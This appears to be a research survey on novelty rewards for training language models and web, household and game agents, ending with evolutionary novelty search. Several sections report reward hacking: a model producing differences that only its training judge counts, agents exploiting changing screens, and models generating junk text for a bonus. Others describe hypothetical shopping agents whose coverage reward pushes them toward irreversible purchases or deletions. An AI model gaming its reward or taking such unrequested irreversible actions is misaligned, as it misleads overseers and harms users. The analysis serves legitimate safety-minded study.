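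*Frontier models need only one text* (2026) tested how well Claude Opus 5.5 could group points that make the same argument in two explanations of a document. Agreement between the annotators, and between the annotators and the model, ranged from 0.84 to 0.98. However, the annotators checked groups the model had made, and people may accept a plausible grouping they wouldn't have chosen themselves.

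### When the model trains against the judge

A judge can agree with people on ordinary responses and still fail as a reward, because training changes the responses it has to score. Lee and colleagues tested this with a 35-billion-parameter Qwen judge that rewarded differences in approach. Their training framework, from *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025), includes measures to limit reward hacking.

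The reward did not increase the number of approaches. For models that had not trained against the Qwen judge, an independent GPT judge counted more approaches than the Qwen judge did. After training with the Qwen judge's reward, the order reversed in every version Lee and colleagues tried. In one version, the Qwen judge counted an average of 1.66 approaches in a set of 16 solutions, and the GPT judge counted 1.43. Lee and colleagues conclude that the model had learned to produce differences that only the Qwen judge counted.

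This doesn't prove that DARLING or Uniqueness-Aware RL has the same problem, since they use different judges and combine the reward with correctness in different ways. Their gains in pass@k are real improvements in finding correct answers. But neither study used an independent judge to compare the number of strategies in its trained model's solutions with the number in a GRPO-trained model's solutions, the test that exposed the failure here.

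## What counts as new when the model acts in an environment?

When a model clicks buttons, calls tools or plays a game, software can record where its actions led without relying on a judge, and rewording a command doesn't take the model anywhere new. The designer still has to choose what counts as a state, which could be the text on the screen, the program code that has run, or an item on a list of things worth finding. The model learns different habits from each.

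### Penalizing repeated observations

*Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* defines novelty by the text that the environment returns. The researchers train a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with PPO and keep a list of every observation in the current episode. The agent loses 1/40 of the reward for completing the task if an action returns text already on the list, but it earns nothing extra for a new observation.

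Suppose an episode has L observations, D of them repeats, and each repeat costs γ:

distinct observations = L − D

total novelty reward = −γD = −γ × (L − distinct observations)

An episode of 50 observations with 20 repeats contains 30 distinct ones and incurs a penalty equal to half the success reward. For a fixed episode length, minimizing the penalty maximizes the number of distinct observations. This no longer holds if the agent can finish early, because an episode with no repeats incurs no penalty whether it has ten observations or fifty. The agent therefore gains nothing by exploring further once it can complete the task. During training, the number of distinct observations per episode first rose to about 22, then fell to about 19 as the agent began to finish sooner.

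The researchers tested the penalty in ALFWorld, a text-based household where an agent has to find, clean, heat or move objects. They trained two agents for 100 steps with identical settings apart from the penalty. The table shows the agents' results over 128 episodes in rooms that neither had seen in training.

| | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Steps that repeat an earlier observation | 61.8% | 36.6% |
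| Distinct locations visited per episode | 4.9 | 6.9 |
| Episodes in which the agent finds the object | 64.8% | 85.9% |
| Tasks completed | 34.4% | 52.3% |

There was only one training run of each kind, but the timing supports the explanation, because the penalized agent explored more widely before its success rate pulled ahead.

Part of the gain came from how the penalty handles errors. ALFWorld returns "Nothing happens." for every impossible command. The first such message in an episode counts as new, so the agent can try something doubtful without a penalty. Every later one counts as a repeat, even if a different command caused it. With the penalty, the number of impossible commands after the first fell from 10.1 to 5.1 per episode.

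The evidence from WebShop, a simulated online shop, is weaker. A fully trained agent completed 78.3% of shopping tasks, compared with a published 65.0% for GiGPO, a training algorithm designed for agents. But it repeated itself in 40.8% of steps, almost as often as a GiGPO agent (43.3%), so less repetition probably doesn't explain most of the difference.

### Rewarding code that has not run before

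A web page can look different without the agent having done anything different. Tian, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Agent Memory and Exploration Learning via Novelty Signals*, therefore measure novelty in the application's program code. Their method, JAMEL, adds up the lines, branches, statements and functions that have run at least once:

C(t) = lines + branches + statements + functions

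reward = 1 if C(t) > C(t − 1), otherwise 0

Opening a menu for the first time might run 300 new lines of code and earn a reward of 1. Opening it again earns 0, even after a restart, because the record of which lines have run persists across episodes. An agent therefore can't keep collecting rewards by cycling through the same few screens. The reward doesn't depend on how much new code runs, so a single new branch earns as much as a whole new section of the application.

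Tian and colleagues used this reward to select training data and left reinforcement learning with it to future work. They had a general-purpose language model explore 86 web applications and kept each episode up to its last rewarded step. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model to imitate the actions in the resulting 24,000 samples. A second, smaller model compresses each past step into a single vector, so the agent can use what it has already tried without rereading its whole history.

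The researchers then gave each agent 50 steps in each of ten applications that were not in the training data, and counted the steps that ran new code.

| Agent | Steps that ran new code, out of 50 |
|---|---|
| JAMEL | 20.7 |
| MAI-UI-8B | 8.4 |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 5.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, full history as text | 19.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, full history and a screenshot | 20.9 |

JAMEL matched the Gemini agents while using about one-twentieth as much input. The comparison with the two smaller agents is less informative because their developers had not trained them to run new code and JAMEL has a different kind of memory. Tian and colleagues did not test whether the exploration helps an agent complete tasks afterwards.

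### Clocks, advertisements and changing screens

A ticking clock runs the same code every second, so it stops earning a coverage reward almost immediately. But a reward based on exact text fails, because a page that shows the time counts as new whenever the time changes. If every observation in the household experiment had included a ticking clock, the penalty would never have applied. *Productive State-Space Exploration* relies on ALFWorld's fixed phrases and suggests comparing embeddings where observations are noisy.

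Rewarding changes on the screen makes the problem worse. In *ScreenExplorer*, Niu, Ji and colleagues (2025) trained an agent on a live computer desktop. They note that news pages and file browsers change over time. The reward includes how much the screen changes after each action, how much later screens differ from earlier ones, and the error of a model that predicts the next screen. An agent could earn the reward for changes after each action by waiting while an animated advertisement plays, or by switching back and forth between two very different windows. Training took the agent from worst to best among the compared models at exploring diverse screens, but Niu and colleagues measured diversity with the same kind of similarity score that the reward uses.

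Onoda, Kawano and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Exposures Does a World Model Need?*, keep the screen as the state but remove two sources of false novelty. Their agent plays ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games on a grid of coloured cells. A small network predicts the frame that each untried action would produce, and the agent favours actions whose predicted frames are most unlike those already seen in the level:

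novelty = max(0, distance to the nearest frame seen − j × r)

Here r is the network's median prediction error over the last 20 moves, and j is the number of moves ahead. If r is 0.3, a predicted frame 0.2 away from the nearest known frame scores 0, because the difference could be prediction error. A frame 1.1 away scores 0.8 if it is predicted one move ahead, or 0.5 if it is predicted two moves ahead.

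The second correction filters out changes the agent doesn't control, such as a timer counting down. If the network predicts that a cell will change to the same colour whatever the agent does, the agent ignores that cell. The correction doesn't filter out random changes that the agent can trigger, such as a noisy TV that shows a random image each time the agent presses the remote.

The complete agent scored 0.46 out of 100 for efficient play, compared with 0.15 for an explorer that chose among untried actions at random, so both played very inefficiently. Most of the improvement came from continuing to train the network during play, since the agent scored only 0.18 with the network frozen. Ignoring the timers made no measurable difference, and Onoda and colleagues did not test the agent without the error correction, so there is no evidence yet that either correction contributed to the improvement.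 The games are also deterministic. On a page full of unpredictable advertisements, r would rise, and small but real changes might fall below it.

Even with a perfect predictor, novelty did not reliably guide the agent to the goal. The agent failed to clear any level in five of the 25 games. When a winning move was available, it chose a different move 20% of the time, though it picked moves at random a fifth of the time, which could account for most of these misses.

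### Who decides what is worth finding?

Code coverage gives the same credit for a trivial settings page as for the checkout. A designer who knows the environment can instead list what an explorer ought to find. Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, do this with Exploration Checkpoint Coverage:

coverage = checkpoints reached / all checkpoints

A program reads the environment's internal records and lists its locations, its objects and the actions that work on them, then removes duplicates and irrelevant entries. In ALFWorld, the listed objects are the items and receptacles that matter for the tasks. The program checks what the agent has found by matching text, so there is no judge for the agent to fool, but the list reflects somebody's view of what matters. The method also needs the environment's internal records, which wouldn't be available for an agent on somebody else's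 website.

Ye and colleagues use GRPO to train the agent on five rollouts with a task for every one without. The agent is rewarded for completing the task when it has one, and otherwise its reward equals its coverage. The next table shows average success for Qwen3-4B across ALFWorld, a simulated science laboratory called ScienceWorld, and a crafting game. In the last column, the agent first explored without a task, wrote a summary of what it found, and then attempted the task with the summary in its prompt.

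| Training | Success without exploring first | Success after exploring first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.4% | 21.2% |
| Tasks only | 73.9% | 73.5% |
| Exploration only | 48.7% | 52.1% |
| Five task rollouts to one exploration rollout | 77.2% | 79.5% |

Training on a mixture of task and exploration rollouts helped even when the agent did not explore before attempting the task, so the benefit doesn't depend on the extra exploration steps. In failed attempts, repeated actions made up 63.4% of the total after task-only training and 24.9% after mixed training. But the benefit depends on the ratio. On ALFWorld, reversing it to five exploration rollouts for every task rollout lowered success without prior exploration from 90.5% to 79.5%, below the 84.6% from training on tasks alone.

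Lei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *STATE2STATE* for leaving the choice of states to chance. An explorer takes random actions, and the observations it reaches become goals for later training. The agent sees the text of a target observation and earns a reward of 1 if it makes the environment produce exactly that text. Lei and colleagues remove error messages, replay each route three times to check that it still leads to the target, and limit how often the same target appears. Novelty therefore affects which goals the agent practises but does not itself earn a reward.

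One argument for random exploration is that a language model tends to do what people would do. When asked to explore a laboratory, it tries things that resemble human tasks and misses the rest. On ScienceWorld, Qwen3-4B completed 49.6% of tasks after ordinary reinforcement learning. Practising first on targets found by a language model raised this to 52.6%, and practising first on targets found at random raised it to 55.5%. With 800 test tasks, the 2.9-point difference between the two kinds of target could be due to chance, but random exploration also takes much less compute.

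The ScienceWorld explorer acted only partly at random. It skipped combinations of actions and objects that made no sense, favoured movement early in an episode, and later favoured actions that change something. Practice at reaching arbitrary states was also not enough by itself. Before any training on human tasks, it lowered Qwen3-4B's success on ScienceWorld from 23.6% to 21.0%.

### When exploring first makes things worse

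The untrained model in the previous table did worse when it explored before acting. To investigate, Ye and colleagues had seven models explore for the same Qwen3-4B agent, which then attempted the tasks using each model's notes. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 89.5% of the checkpoints, and its notes raised the agent's success rate by 8.6 percentage points. GPT-4.1 reached 49.3%, and its notes raised the success rate by 2.0 points. The other five, all small open models, reached between 12.6% and 30.9%, and their notes lowered the success rate by 0.7 to 2.2 points.

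Ye and colleagues attribute the harm to shallow exploration, which fills the prompt with incomplete or misleading notes. Coverage can't be the whole explanation, because among the five small models, the one with the lowest coverage did less damage than the one with the highest. A stronger model probably also writes better notes.

Training on tasks alone made exploration shallower, lowering Qwen3-4B's average coverage from 28.5% to 18.8%. In one example, a model trained this way had 50 steps to explore a bedroom but stopped after one without touching anything, and its notes described households in general. The model trained on the mixture used 49 steps in the same room and learned that it could hold only one object at a time and had to open a drawer to see inside.

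### An agent in an online shop

Suppose an agent with no task explores an online shop. It has already seen one product page, and a customer's card and address are stored in the account. The table shows what counts as new under each definition of a state.

| What the agent does | Exact text | Program code | Checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reloads a page that shows the time | New | Not new | Not new |
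| Opens a second product page | New | Not new | New if listed |
| Enters an invalid card number | New | New | New if listed |
| Deletes the saved address | New | New | New if listed |
| Places an order | New | New | New if listed |
| Places a second order of the same kind | New | Not new | Not new |

An agent rewarded for new text in an online shop could open product pages all day, or keep buying things because every confirmation shows a new order number. Rewarding code coverage avoids both problems, because the shop runs the same code for every product and every ordinary order. But it gives the agent little reason to compare products, which is the main thing a shopper needs. Coverage would be a better reward for testing software, since the agent would try different invalid entries to run the code that handles each error.

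Code coverage also gives the same reward of 1 for reading the returns policy, deleting the address and buying a television. Consequential actions become a larger share of the available reward as the agent uses up the harmless ones. Suppose the shop has 60 harmless functions and 5 that spend money or delete something. The 5 make up 8% of the unexplored functions at the start, and half once the agent has run 55 of the harmless ones. Tian and colleagues describe this growing scarcity as a natural curriculum that pushes the agent towards deeper sequences of actions. In a shop, those sequences include checking out.

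A penalty for repeated text gives the agent less reason to buy, because a purchase earns nothing and only avoids the small penalty for seeing an old page again. A checkpoint list can leave purchases out. If it includes them, looking at the button isn't enough, because Ye and colleagues give credit for an action only when the agent carries it out successfully.

### Actions that the agent cannot undo

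Tian and colleagues don't discuss irreversible actions, although their apps included shopping apps such as Taobao and Temu. *Productive State-Space Exploration* doesn't discuss them either, and tests its shopping agent only in a simulation. Lei and colleagues, whose phone experiment included shopping screens, don't treat irreversible actions differently from others. Their method needs an environment that can be reset, which makes a mistaken purchase harmless during training but gives the agent no reason to avoid one later.

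Ye and colleagues come closest to addressing the problem. They prompt the agent to keep track of which actions are reversible, but their reward doesn't distinguish between reversible and irreversible actions. They also tell the agent not to assume what an action does but to "execute it and observe the actual result". In a real shop, an agent that followed this advice would learn that an order is final only after placing it. Ye and colleagues recommend permission controls, monitoring and human oversight of high-stakes actions when such agents are deployed.

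*WebOperator* (Dihan, Hashem and colleagues, 2025) takes a more concrete approach, searching the web for a solution at run time without any training. It points out that earlier search agents assumed they could undo every action. Its agent sorts actions into safe and destructive ones, tries the safe ones first, and puts off destructive ones until they seem worthwhile. Before acting, the agent treats most button clicks and Enter key presses as potentially destructive, except clicks on buttons labelled "back" or "search". After acting, it checks the type of request the browser sent. A GET request normally only fetches data, while POST, PUT, PATCH and DELETE requests usually change something on the server.

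A designer could use the same signals to withhold a novelty bonus from destructive actions, though none of these papers tests that. The signals are also rough, since a link can delete something and a POST request can be harmless. WebOperator uses them mainly to protect its search, because a permanent change can prevent it from returning to an earlier page. The check on the browser's requests uses more information than the other check, but it identifies a purchase only after the shop has received the order.

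## New compared with what?

The household agent's list of observations starts empty in every episode, whereas the record of code that has run carries over. Opening the same menu in every episode would therefore count as new each time if judged against a list that resets, but only once if judged against a record that persists. The same problem arises with text, since a correct proof can be unlike the others in its group and still be the hundredth of its kind that the model has written during training.

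### Eight rollouts, two methods

Suppose a model solves a problem correctly in all eight rollouts, seven times by method A and once by method B. A group bonus gives each rollout the share of the other seven that use a different method. An archive bonus equals 1/√N, where N counts every use of the method since training began, including the current group. The table shows both bonuses over the same hypothetical training run, assuming about 400 uses of each method by update 100.

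| Update | Rollouts (A, B) | Group bonus for A | Group bonus for B | Archive bonus for A | Archive bonus for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7, 1 | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 5, 3 | 0.43 | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 2, 6 | 0.86 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 5, 3 | 0.43 | 0.71 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| 100 | 4, 4 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

With the group bonus, B gains until it becomes the more common method at the third update. A is then rarer, so the bonus makes it more common again. This can go on indefinitely, because the group bonus never runs out. The archive bonus is still larger for B at the third update, since the model has used B 10 times in total and A 14 times, but the archive bonuses for both methods shrink and eventually neither earns much. If the model then tries a third method, its bonus is 1.00 under either scheme. That is about twenty times the archive bonus for A or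 B, but less than twice the group bonus for either.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation can undo this fading, because it removes the scale of the bonus when all eight rollouts are correct. At the fourth update, either bonus gives each B rollout an advantage of +1.29 and each A rollout −0.77, although the gap between A and B before the division is six times larger with the group bonus. An archive bonus therefore fades only if the designer leaves out the division or adds the bonus after it, as Song and colleagues do.

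### The other rollouts in the group

Comparing responses within a group reinforces variety among responses the model produces at the same time. Song and colleagues call this batch exploration, and call comparison with all earlier training historical exploration. In their experiments with final answers, the historical bonus barely increased the variety within a group. On unsolved questions, it added about 0.05 different answers per eight rollouts, compared with about 0.6 for the batch penalty. Over all of training, however, the historical bonus led the model to solve more questions and try more answers. By the end of training, the batch penalty had better preserved pass@k at large k.

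The weakness of batch exploration is that a model can satisfy it by giving the same eight answers at every update. *The Past Is Not Past* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar objection to the method of Hu and colleagues, which compares strategies only within the current batch.

A group bonus also can't bring back a method that has dropped out of the group. If all eight rollouts use method A, they all earn the same bonus, so the bonus doesn't steer training toward method B. A method with a probability of 1% has about an 8% chance of appearing at least once in 8 rollouts, and a 47% chance in 64. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) describes this problem in a model that chooses between a key, which usually works, and a hammer, which is worth trying after the key has failed. Where the base model rarely switched to the hammer, reinforcement learning cut that already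 small probability by between a quarter and a half. Changing the comparison set doesn't solve this, because every bonus scores only what the model samples.

### Everything produced earlier in training

Rewarding novelty relative to an archive of past outputs reinforces whatever the model has seldom done before. Final answers recur, so they can be counted, but a long solution almost never appears twice word for word, and an exact count would treat nearly every solution as new. *Count Counts* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a method called MERCI, which instead estimates a pseudo-count that also reflects how often the model has produced similar texts.

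Each time the model reaches a state, meaning the question and the text written so far, the software flips 20 coins and records each result as +1 or −1. A small network learns to predict the results from a hidden state, which comes from a separate copy of the language model. After one visit, the network can reproduce the flips exactly, so its squared outputs average 1. After two visits, it has two conflicting records to match. Its best prediction is their average, which is +1 or −1 where the flips agree and 0 where they differ, so the squares average about 1/2. After N visits they average about 1/N:

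‖f(s)‖² / d ≈ 1 / N(s)

Here f(s) is the network's output for state s, and d is the number of coins. Similar hidden states produce similar outputs, so a slightly reworded solution can receive much of the original's count.

MERCI averages these values over selected tokens, takes the square root, and standardizes the result within the group. Standardizing discards the absolute size of the counts, so even when every solution in a group is very familiar, the least familiar one can earn a bonus. MERCI therefore reduces the bonus's weight on a schedule, from a peak of 0.4 to about 0.18 when GRPO training ends at step 120. A cap lets the bonus raise a positive advantage by at most half, or cancel at most half of a negative one. If all rollouts succeed or all fail, the advantages and the cap are 0, so MERCI would give no bonus to the rare method in the eight-rollout example.

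The table shows results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B in mathematics and for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Spider, a test of writing database queries that was not used in training.

| Test | Before training | GRPO | GRPO with MERCI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six mathematics benchmarks, average pass@k (k from 8 to 256) | 60.5% | 65.8% | 67.4% |
| AIME 2025, pass@256 | 53.3% | 50.0% | 60.0% |
| Spider, one attempt | 69.0% | 74.7% | 78.0% |
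| Spider, pass@16 | 94.6% | 82.9% | 85.6% |

The gain on AIME 2025 was three problems out of thirty, and pass@k fell slightly on three of the six mathematics benchmarks. On Spider, GRPO lowered pass@16 by 11.7 points, and MERCI recovered only 2.7 of those points.

Keeping a history doesn't protect against noise, because a new random string won't be in it. Zhang, Li and colleagues filter out meaningless repetition, unnecessary code and rare characters that the model generates to earn the bonus. Without this filter, average pass@k was 63.8%, below plain GRPO.

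A designer can also use an archive to penalize what is old instead of rewarding what is new. MEDS, the method of Liu and colleagues, remembers the model's wrong answers to each problem. It groups them using the scores that successive layers of the model give to the first token of the final answer, and reduces the reward according to the size of the group:

penalty = min(α log(n + 1), β)

Here n is the number of similar errors recorded. With α = 0.1, β = 0.2 and natural logarithms, the penalty reaches its maximum at seven errors, so an error made seven times is penalized as heavily as one made 700 times. MEDS builds on DAPO, a variant of GRPO that lets unlikely tokens gain probability faster. MEDS raised Qwen3-8B's average pass@128 on five mathematics benchmarks from 80.2% to 84.6%. Two other models gained less, at 1.5 and 1.2 points.

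Unlike a group comparison, a long memory still counts a method as old after the model has stopped using it. If the model used method B 400 times and then abandoned it, returning to B would earn almost no novelty bonus. With a shorter memory, B would eventually count as new again. *ExTra*, for example, keeps only the six most recent correct responses to each prompt.

### The current model

The comparison can be with the current model, so that a response counts as new if the model assigns it a low probability. *Rewarding the Unlikely*, by Andre He, Daniel Fried and Sean Welleck, applies this to proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. For the first 800 training problems, the researchers compared the probability of each correct proof before and after GRPO. Training usually raised the probability of proofs that were already likely, but almost never raised that of the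 least likely ones. The researchers call this rank bias.

Their Unlikeliness reward ranks the proofs sampled for a theorem by their probability under the current model, with rank 0 for the most probable:

reward = R × (1 − 0.25 × (G − rank) / G)

R is 1 for a correct proof and 0 for a wrong one, and G is the number of proofs, which is 32 in these experiments. A correct proof gets a reward of 0.75 if it is the most probable of the 32 and 0.99 if it is the least probable. A wrong proof gets no reward. The method skips theorems where all 32 proofs are correct or all are wrong.

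The number of different proofs per step fell during training in every version, and later recovered only in the one that also made two passes over each batch. He, Fried and Welleck suggest that the reward corrects itself by holding back the dominant proofs until rarer ones reappear. The group bonus in the eight-rollout example moves back and forth for the same reason. Differences in rank also never shrink, since even 32 almost equally probable proofs are still ranked from first to last.

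Like a surprisal bonus, the ranking favours unusual wording, so among several proofs that use the same method, the one with the oddest variable names tends to get the largest reward. The ranking probably favours longer proofs too, because each additional token lowers the probability of the whole proof.

The reward improved pass@k at large k and slightly lowered pass@1 and pass@2. But the researchers also strengthened the penalty for drifting from the reference model, and some versions made several passes over each batch. The table shows how many of 9,600 training theorems each version solved.

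| Training | Theorems solved |
|---|---|
| None | 7,707 |
| GRPO | 7,860 |
| Stronger penalty, two passes | 8,008 |
| Stronger penalty, one pass, Unlikeliness reward | 8,023 |
| Stronger penalty, two passes, Unlikeliness reward | 8,065 |

With two passes, the reward itself added only 57 theorems. However, it achieved about as much as a second pass and took less time. RepExp's advantage over Unlikeliness at large k suggests that probability is not the best measure of novelty.

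### A frozen earlier model

Rewarding a model for differing from a frozen copy of an earlier model reinforces departures from where training began. Ordinary training produces few large departures. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) examines the positions where reinforcement learning substantially changed a model's next-token predictions. After training with DAPO, only about 5% of the new top choices at these positions had a probability below 1% under the base model. With a simpler training recipe, almost none did. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) likewise finds that training mainly strengthens responses the base model already favoured, whether or not they are correct.

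Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, reward correct responses that a frozen model finds surprising. They first trained a 7-billion-parameter model to imitate another model's solutions to logic puzzles, then froze a copy and continued with reinforcement learning on puzzles. A response's novelty score is the average surprisal of its 100 most surprising tokens under the frozen copy:

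s = average of the 100 largest values of −log π₀(oₜ | q, o₁ … oₜ₋₁)

reward = R + 0.1 × clip((s − μ) / σ, −2, 2)

Here π₀ is the frozen copy, q is the puzzle, oₜ is the token at position t, and R is the ordinary reward. The mean μ and standard deviation σ are computed over only the correct responses to the same puzzle, and wrong responses get no bonus. Responses could run to about 25,000 tokens, most of them predictable, so averaging over every token would have given all responses nearly the same score. Using only the top 100 tokens made the differences between scores more than ten times larger.

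The researchers then tested the model on OlymMATH-Hard, a set of 100 difficult mathematics problems, although neither stage of training had included mathematics. They also trained a classifier to count how often a response proposed a tentative hypothesis or backtracked from a failed approach. They used GSPO, a relative of GRPO, for reinforcement learning.

| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@32 | Hypotheses per response | Backtracks per response |
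|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5% | 16.0% | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Imitation only | 2.7% | 23.0% | 2.02 | 0.41 |
| Imitation, then GSPO | 2.8% | 29.0% | 0.59 | 0.08 |
| Imitation, then GSPO with the bonus | 3.2% | 36.0% | 1.20 | 0.41 |

GSPO made the model calculate and check for longer but reconsider less, and the bonus restored much of the reconsidering. On a problem about the angle between two lines in a tetrahedron, the model trained without the bonus often gave the obtuse angle between two vectors. The model trained with the bonus reached the same value but reconsidered it, and in one response eventually gave the correct acute angle. Comparison with a model that backtracks can still encourage backtracking, probably because a change of direction is surprising at the token where it happens.

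The evidence that the bonus raised pass@32 is weaker than the seven-point gain suggests. The model trained with the bonus solved 16 problems that the model trained without it missed, but missed 9 that the other solved, and a split that uneven could easily arise by chance. On those 16 problems, only 3 of the 24 successful responses contained the pattern of hypothesis and backtracking that the researchers looked for. Accuracy was also lower with the bonus on one of the training puzzles, Bridges (46.0% versus 79.5%), though it was higher on another, Pattern (66.7% versus 53.5%).

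Maniparambil and colleagues argue for measuring novelty against a frozen model because a measure based on the current one "would drift toward whatever the model is already doing well". Once an unusual method becomes common, it no longer counts as new relative to the current model and loses its reward, but it keeps the reward if novelty is measured against a frozen model.

The drift can also be useful. In the eight-rollout example, suppose B scores as more surprising than A under the frozen model. When only one rollout uses B, that rollout's bonus is +0.2. When seven use B, the lone A rollout gets −0.2, so the bonus keeps discouraging A even though A is now rare. If A disappears, nothing brings it back. A moving comparison would favour A once it became rare, and would also give a habit such as backtracking a higher surprise score as it faded. The researchers did not compare their bonus with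 the Unlikeliness reward, so their argument for a fixed target remains untested.

### Human knowledge

All these comparison sets consist of the model's own output or predictions. In an essay for the National Humanities Center, *Can computer models help us to understand human creativity?* (2010), the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden distinguishes two kinds of creativity. Psychological creativity means having a surprising, valuable idea that is new to the person who has it, while historical creativity means having one that nobody has had before. Children can have ideas that are new to them but have been in textbooks for years, and Boden doesn't think this necessarily makes the children less creative.

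None of the training rewards described here measures historical novelty. At most they approximate psychological novelty, and they may not do even that. A proof may have been in a language model's training data before reward training began, even if the model has never written it. A reward that compares outputs with an archive of past rollouts would count that proof as new. Comparing outputs with a frozen model's probabilities is a somewhat better test because those probabilities reflect what the model was trained on, but the model can still assign a low probability to a well-known method if it is rarely used for that sort of problem.

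A designer could approximate historical novelty by searching published work and withholding the bonus when the search finds a match. The search would have to recognize the same idea in different words, which classifiers and judges already struggle to do. Even then, finding no match wouldn't prove the idea was new. On ordinary training problems, almost every correct solution would match something, so the bonus would rarely reward anything useful. If the model did find an unknown proof, it could keep earning the bonus by repeating the proof until somebody added it to the database. A string of 20 random digits has probably never appeared before either, so historical novelty would still need a separate test of value.

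## What does research on open-ended systems say novelty must be joined with?

Open-ended systems keep producing new things with no fixed end point, as biological evolution does. Researchers who study them have long tried to identify what separates worthwhile novelty from random digits. Yet a well-known experiment in the field succeeded while rewarding only novelty.

### A robot that ignores its goal

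Evolutionary algorithms keep a population of candidate solutions, select the best, usually those closest to some objective, and copy them with small random changes. Lehman and Stanley (2011) argue in *Abandoning Objectives* that the objective can mislead the search, because the steps towards a solution often look like steps away from it. They call problems where this happens deceptive. For example, to free your fingers from a Chinese finger trap, you have to push them further in.

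Their algorithm, novelty search, ignores the objective:

1. Run each candidate and describe its behaviour as a list of numbers.
2. Find the k most similar behaviours in the current population and in an archive of earlier candidates.
3. Score the candidate by its average distance from them.
4. Add it to the archive if the score is above a threshold, and breed from the highest scorers.

novelty: ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ dist(x, μᵢ)

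Here x is the candidate's behaviour and μᵢ is its i-th nearest neighbour. With k = 3, a candidate scores 2 if its nearest neighbours are 1, 2 and 3 units away, and 22 if they are 20, 21 and 25 units away.

Lehman and Stanley tested this on simulated robots in a maze, each steered by a small neural network. They described a robot's behaviour only by where it ended up. For comparison, they also selected robots by closeness to the goal in some runs and at random in others. In the harder of two mazes, dead ends run close to the goal, so a robot has to move away from the goal before it can reach it. The table shows the number of runs, out of 40, in which a robot reached the goal.

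| Basis for selection | Medium maze | Hard maze |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 40 | 39 |
| Closeness to the goal | 40 | 3 |
| Random | 21 | 4 |

In the medium maze, novelty search was also about three times as fast, needing 18,274 trials on average against 56,334.

Novelty search also did better at teaching a two-legged robot to walk. Its best walkers travelled 4.04 metres on average, compared with 2.88 metres for those selected for distance. At first, novelty search favours robots that fall over in new ways. Once it has used those up, a robot has to stay upright to do anything new.

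### The walls did part of the work

Novelty search succeeded in the maze partly because people had given it a small and sensible space to explore. The researchers described a robot's behaviour by its end position, so thousands of routes to the same corner counted as one behaviour. The outer walls limited where a robot could end up, so a search that kept reaching new places would probably reach the goal. The choice of end position also reflected what the researchers cared about. When they described behaviour by distance from the goal instead, robots at equal distances on opposite sides of the goal counted as identical, and the search solved the hard maze in only 11 of 40 runs.

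However, novelty search did about as well with a long description of behaviour as with a short one. Lehman and Stanley tested this by recording each robot's position 200 times per trial, which gives 400 numbers. They credit the method that evolves the networks, which starts with small ones and gradually adds parts, so simple behaviours tend to appear before chaotic ones.

Removing two outer walls did much more damage. Novelty search then solved the hard maze in 5 of 100 runs, hardly better than the 2 of 100 for selection by closeness. A robot could now reach a new place by wandering outside the maze in a slightly different direction, without learning anything about mazes.

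A language model is in a similar position, since it can always write another sentence that nobody has written before. A pretrained model can already produce long, elaborate nonsense, so it does not start with simple behaviours.

### Minimal criteria and quality-diversity

One remedy is to search for novelty only among candidates that meet a minimal criterion. Lehman and Stanley suggest this by analogy with nature, where almost any way of life can persist as long as the organism reproduces. In the open maze, a designer could discard every robot that leaves the building. A minimal criterion differs from an objective because candidates gain nothing by exceeding it. Like a quality gate, it gives no guidance when no candidate passes.

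Quality-diversity methods search for the best example of each kind of behaviour. In MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune published in 2015, the designer chooses a few features and divides the space they form into cells. The algorithm repeatedly picks a stored candidate, changes it slightly, and finds the cell where the result belongs. It keeps the result if the cell is empty or if the result is better than the candidate already stored there.

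Suppose the candidates are stories, sorted by genre and ending, and three new ones arrive in turn.

| New story | Quality | Current occupant of its cell | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horror, sad ending | 7 | Quality 6 | Replaces the occupant |
| Horror, sad ending | 5 | Quality 7 | Discarded |
| Comedy, happy ending | 3 | None | Kept |

The weak comedy survives because it doesn't compete with the horror stories. It may lead to a good comedy that a search for the single best story would have missed. But any story can fill an empty cell, so a designer may also want a minimal criterion for entry.

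The designer still has to choose the features. A story with a new narrative structure gets no credit for that structure if the grid records only genre and ending. Adding features quickly becomes impractical because, with ten intervals per feature, two features make 100 cells and six make a million.

Some evidence suggests that novelty and quality help a search in different ways. Lehman and Stanley describe Mouret's (2009) replication of the maze experiment, in which searching for novelty alone found solutions fastest, while searching for both novelty and closeness to the goal found more exact ones.

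### Novel and learnable

Nobody can list in advance all the kinds of proof or story worth finding, the way a maze's designer can draw its walls. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) offers a more general answer. It defines open-endedness by how well an observer can predict what a system produces.

The system produces a sequence of artifacts, which could be proofs, programs or game strategies. The observer studies the first t of them and predicts a later one, artifact T. The loss ℓ(t, T) measures how wrong the prediction is, and E stands for its expected value. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

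novelty: for every t and every T > t, there is a T′ > T such that E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]

learnability: for every T and all t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]

Novelty means that if the observer stops learning at any point, every future artifact is eventually followed by one that is harder to predict. Learnability means that seeing more of the past always makes a given future artifact easier to predict.

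Hughes and colleagues give the example of a student reading another research lab's papers. The lab's work is novel if a student who knows only the papers up to some date would find later ones increasingly surprising. It is learnable if reading the earlier papers helps the student predict the next.

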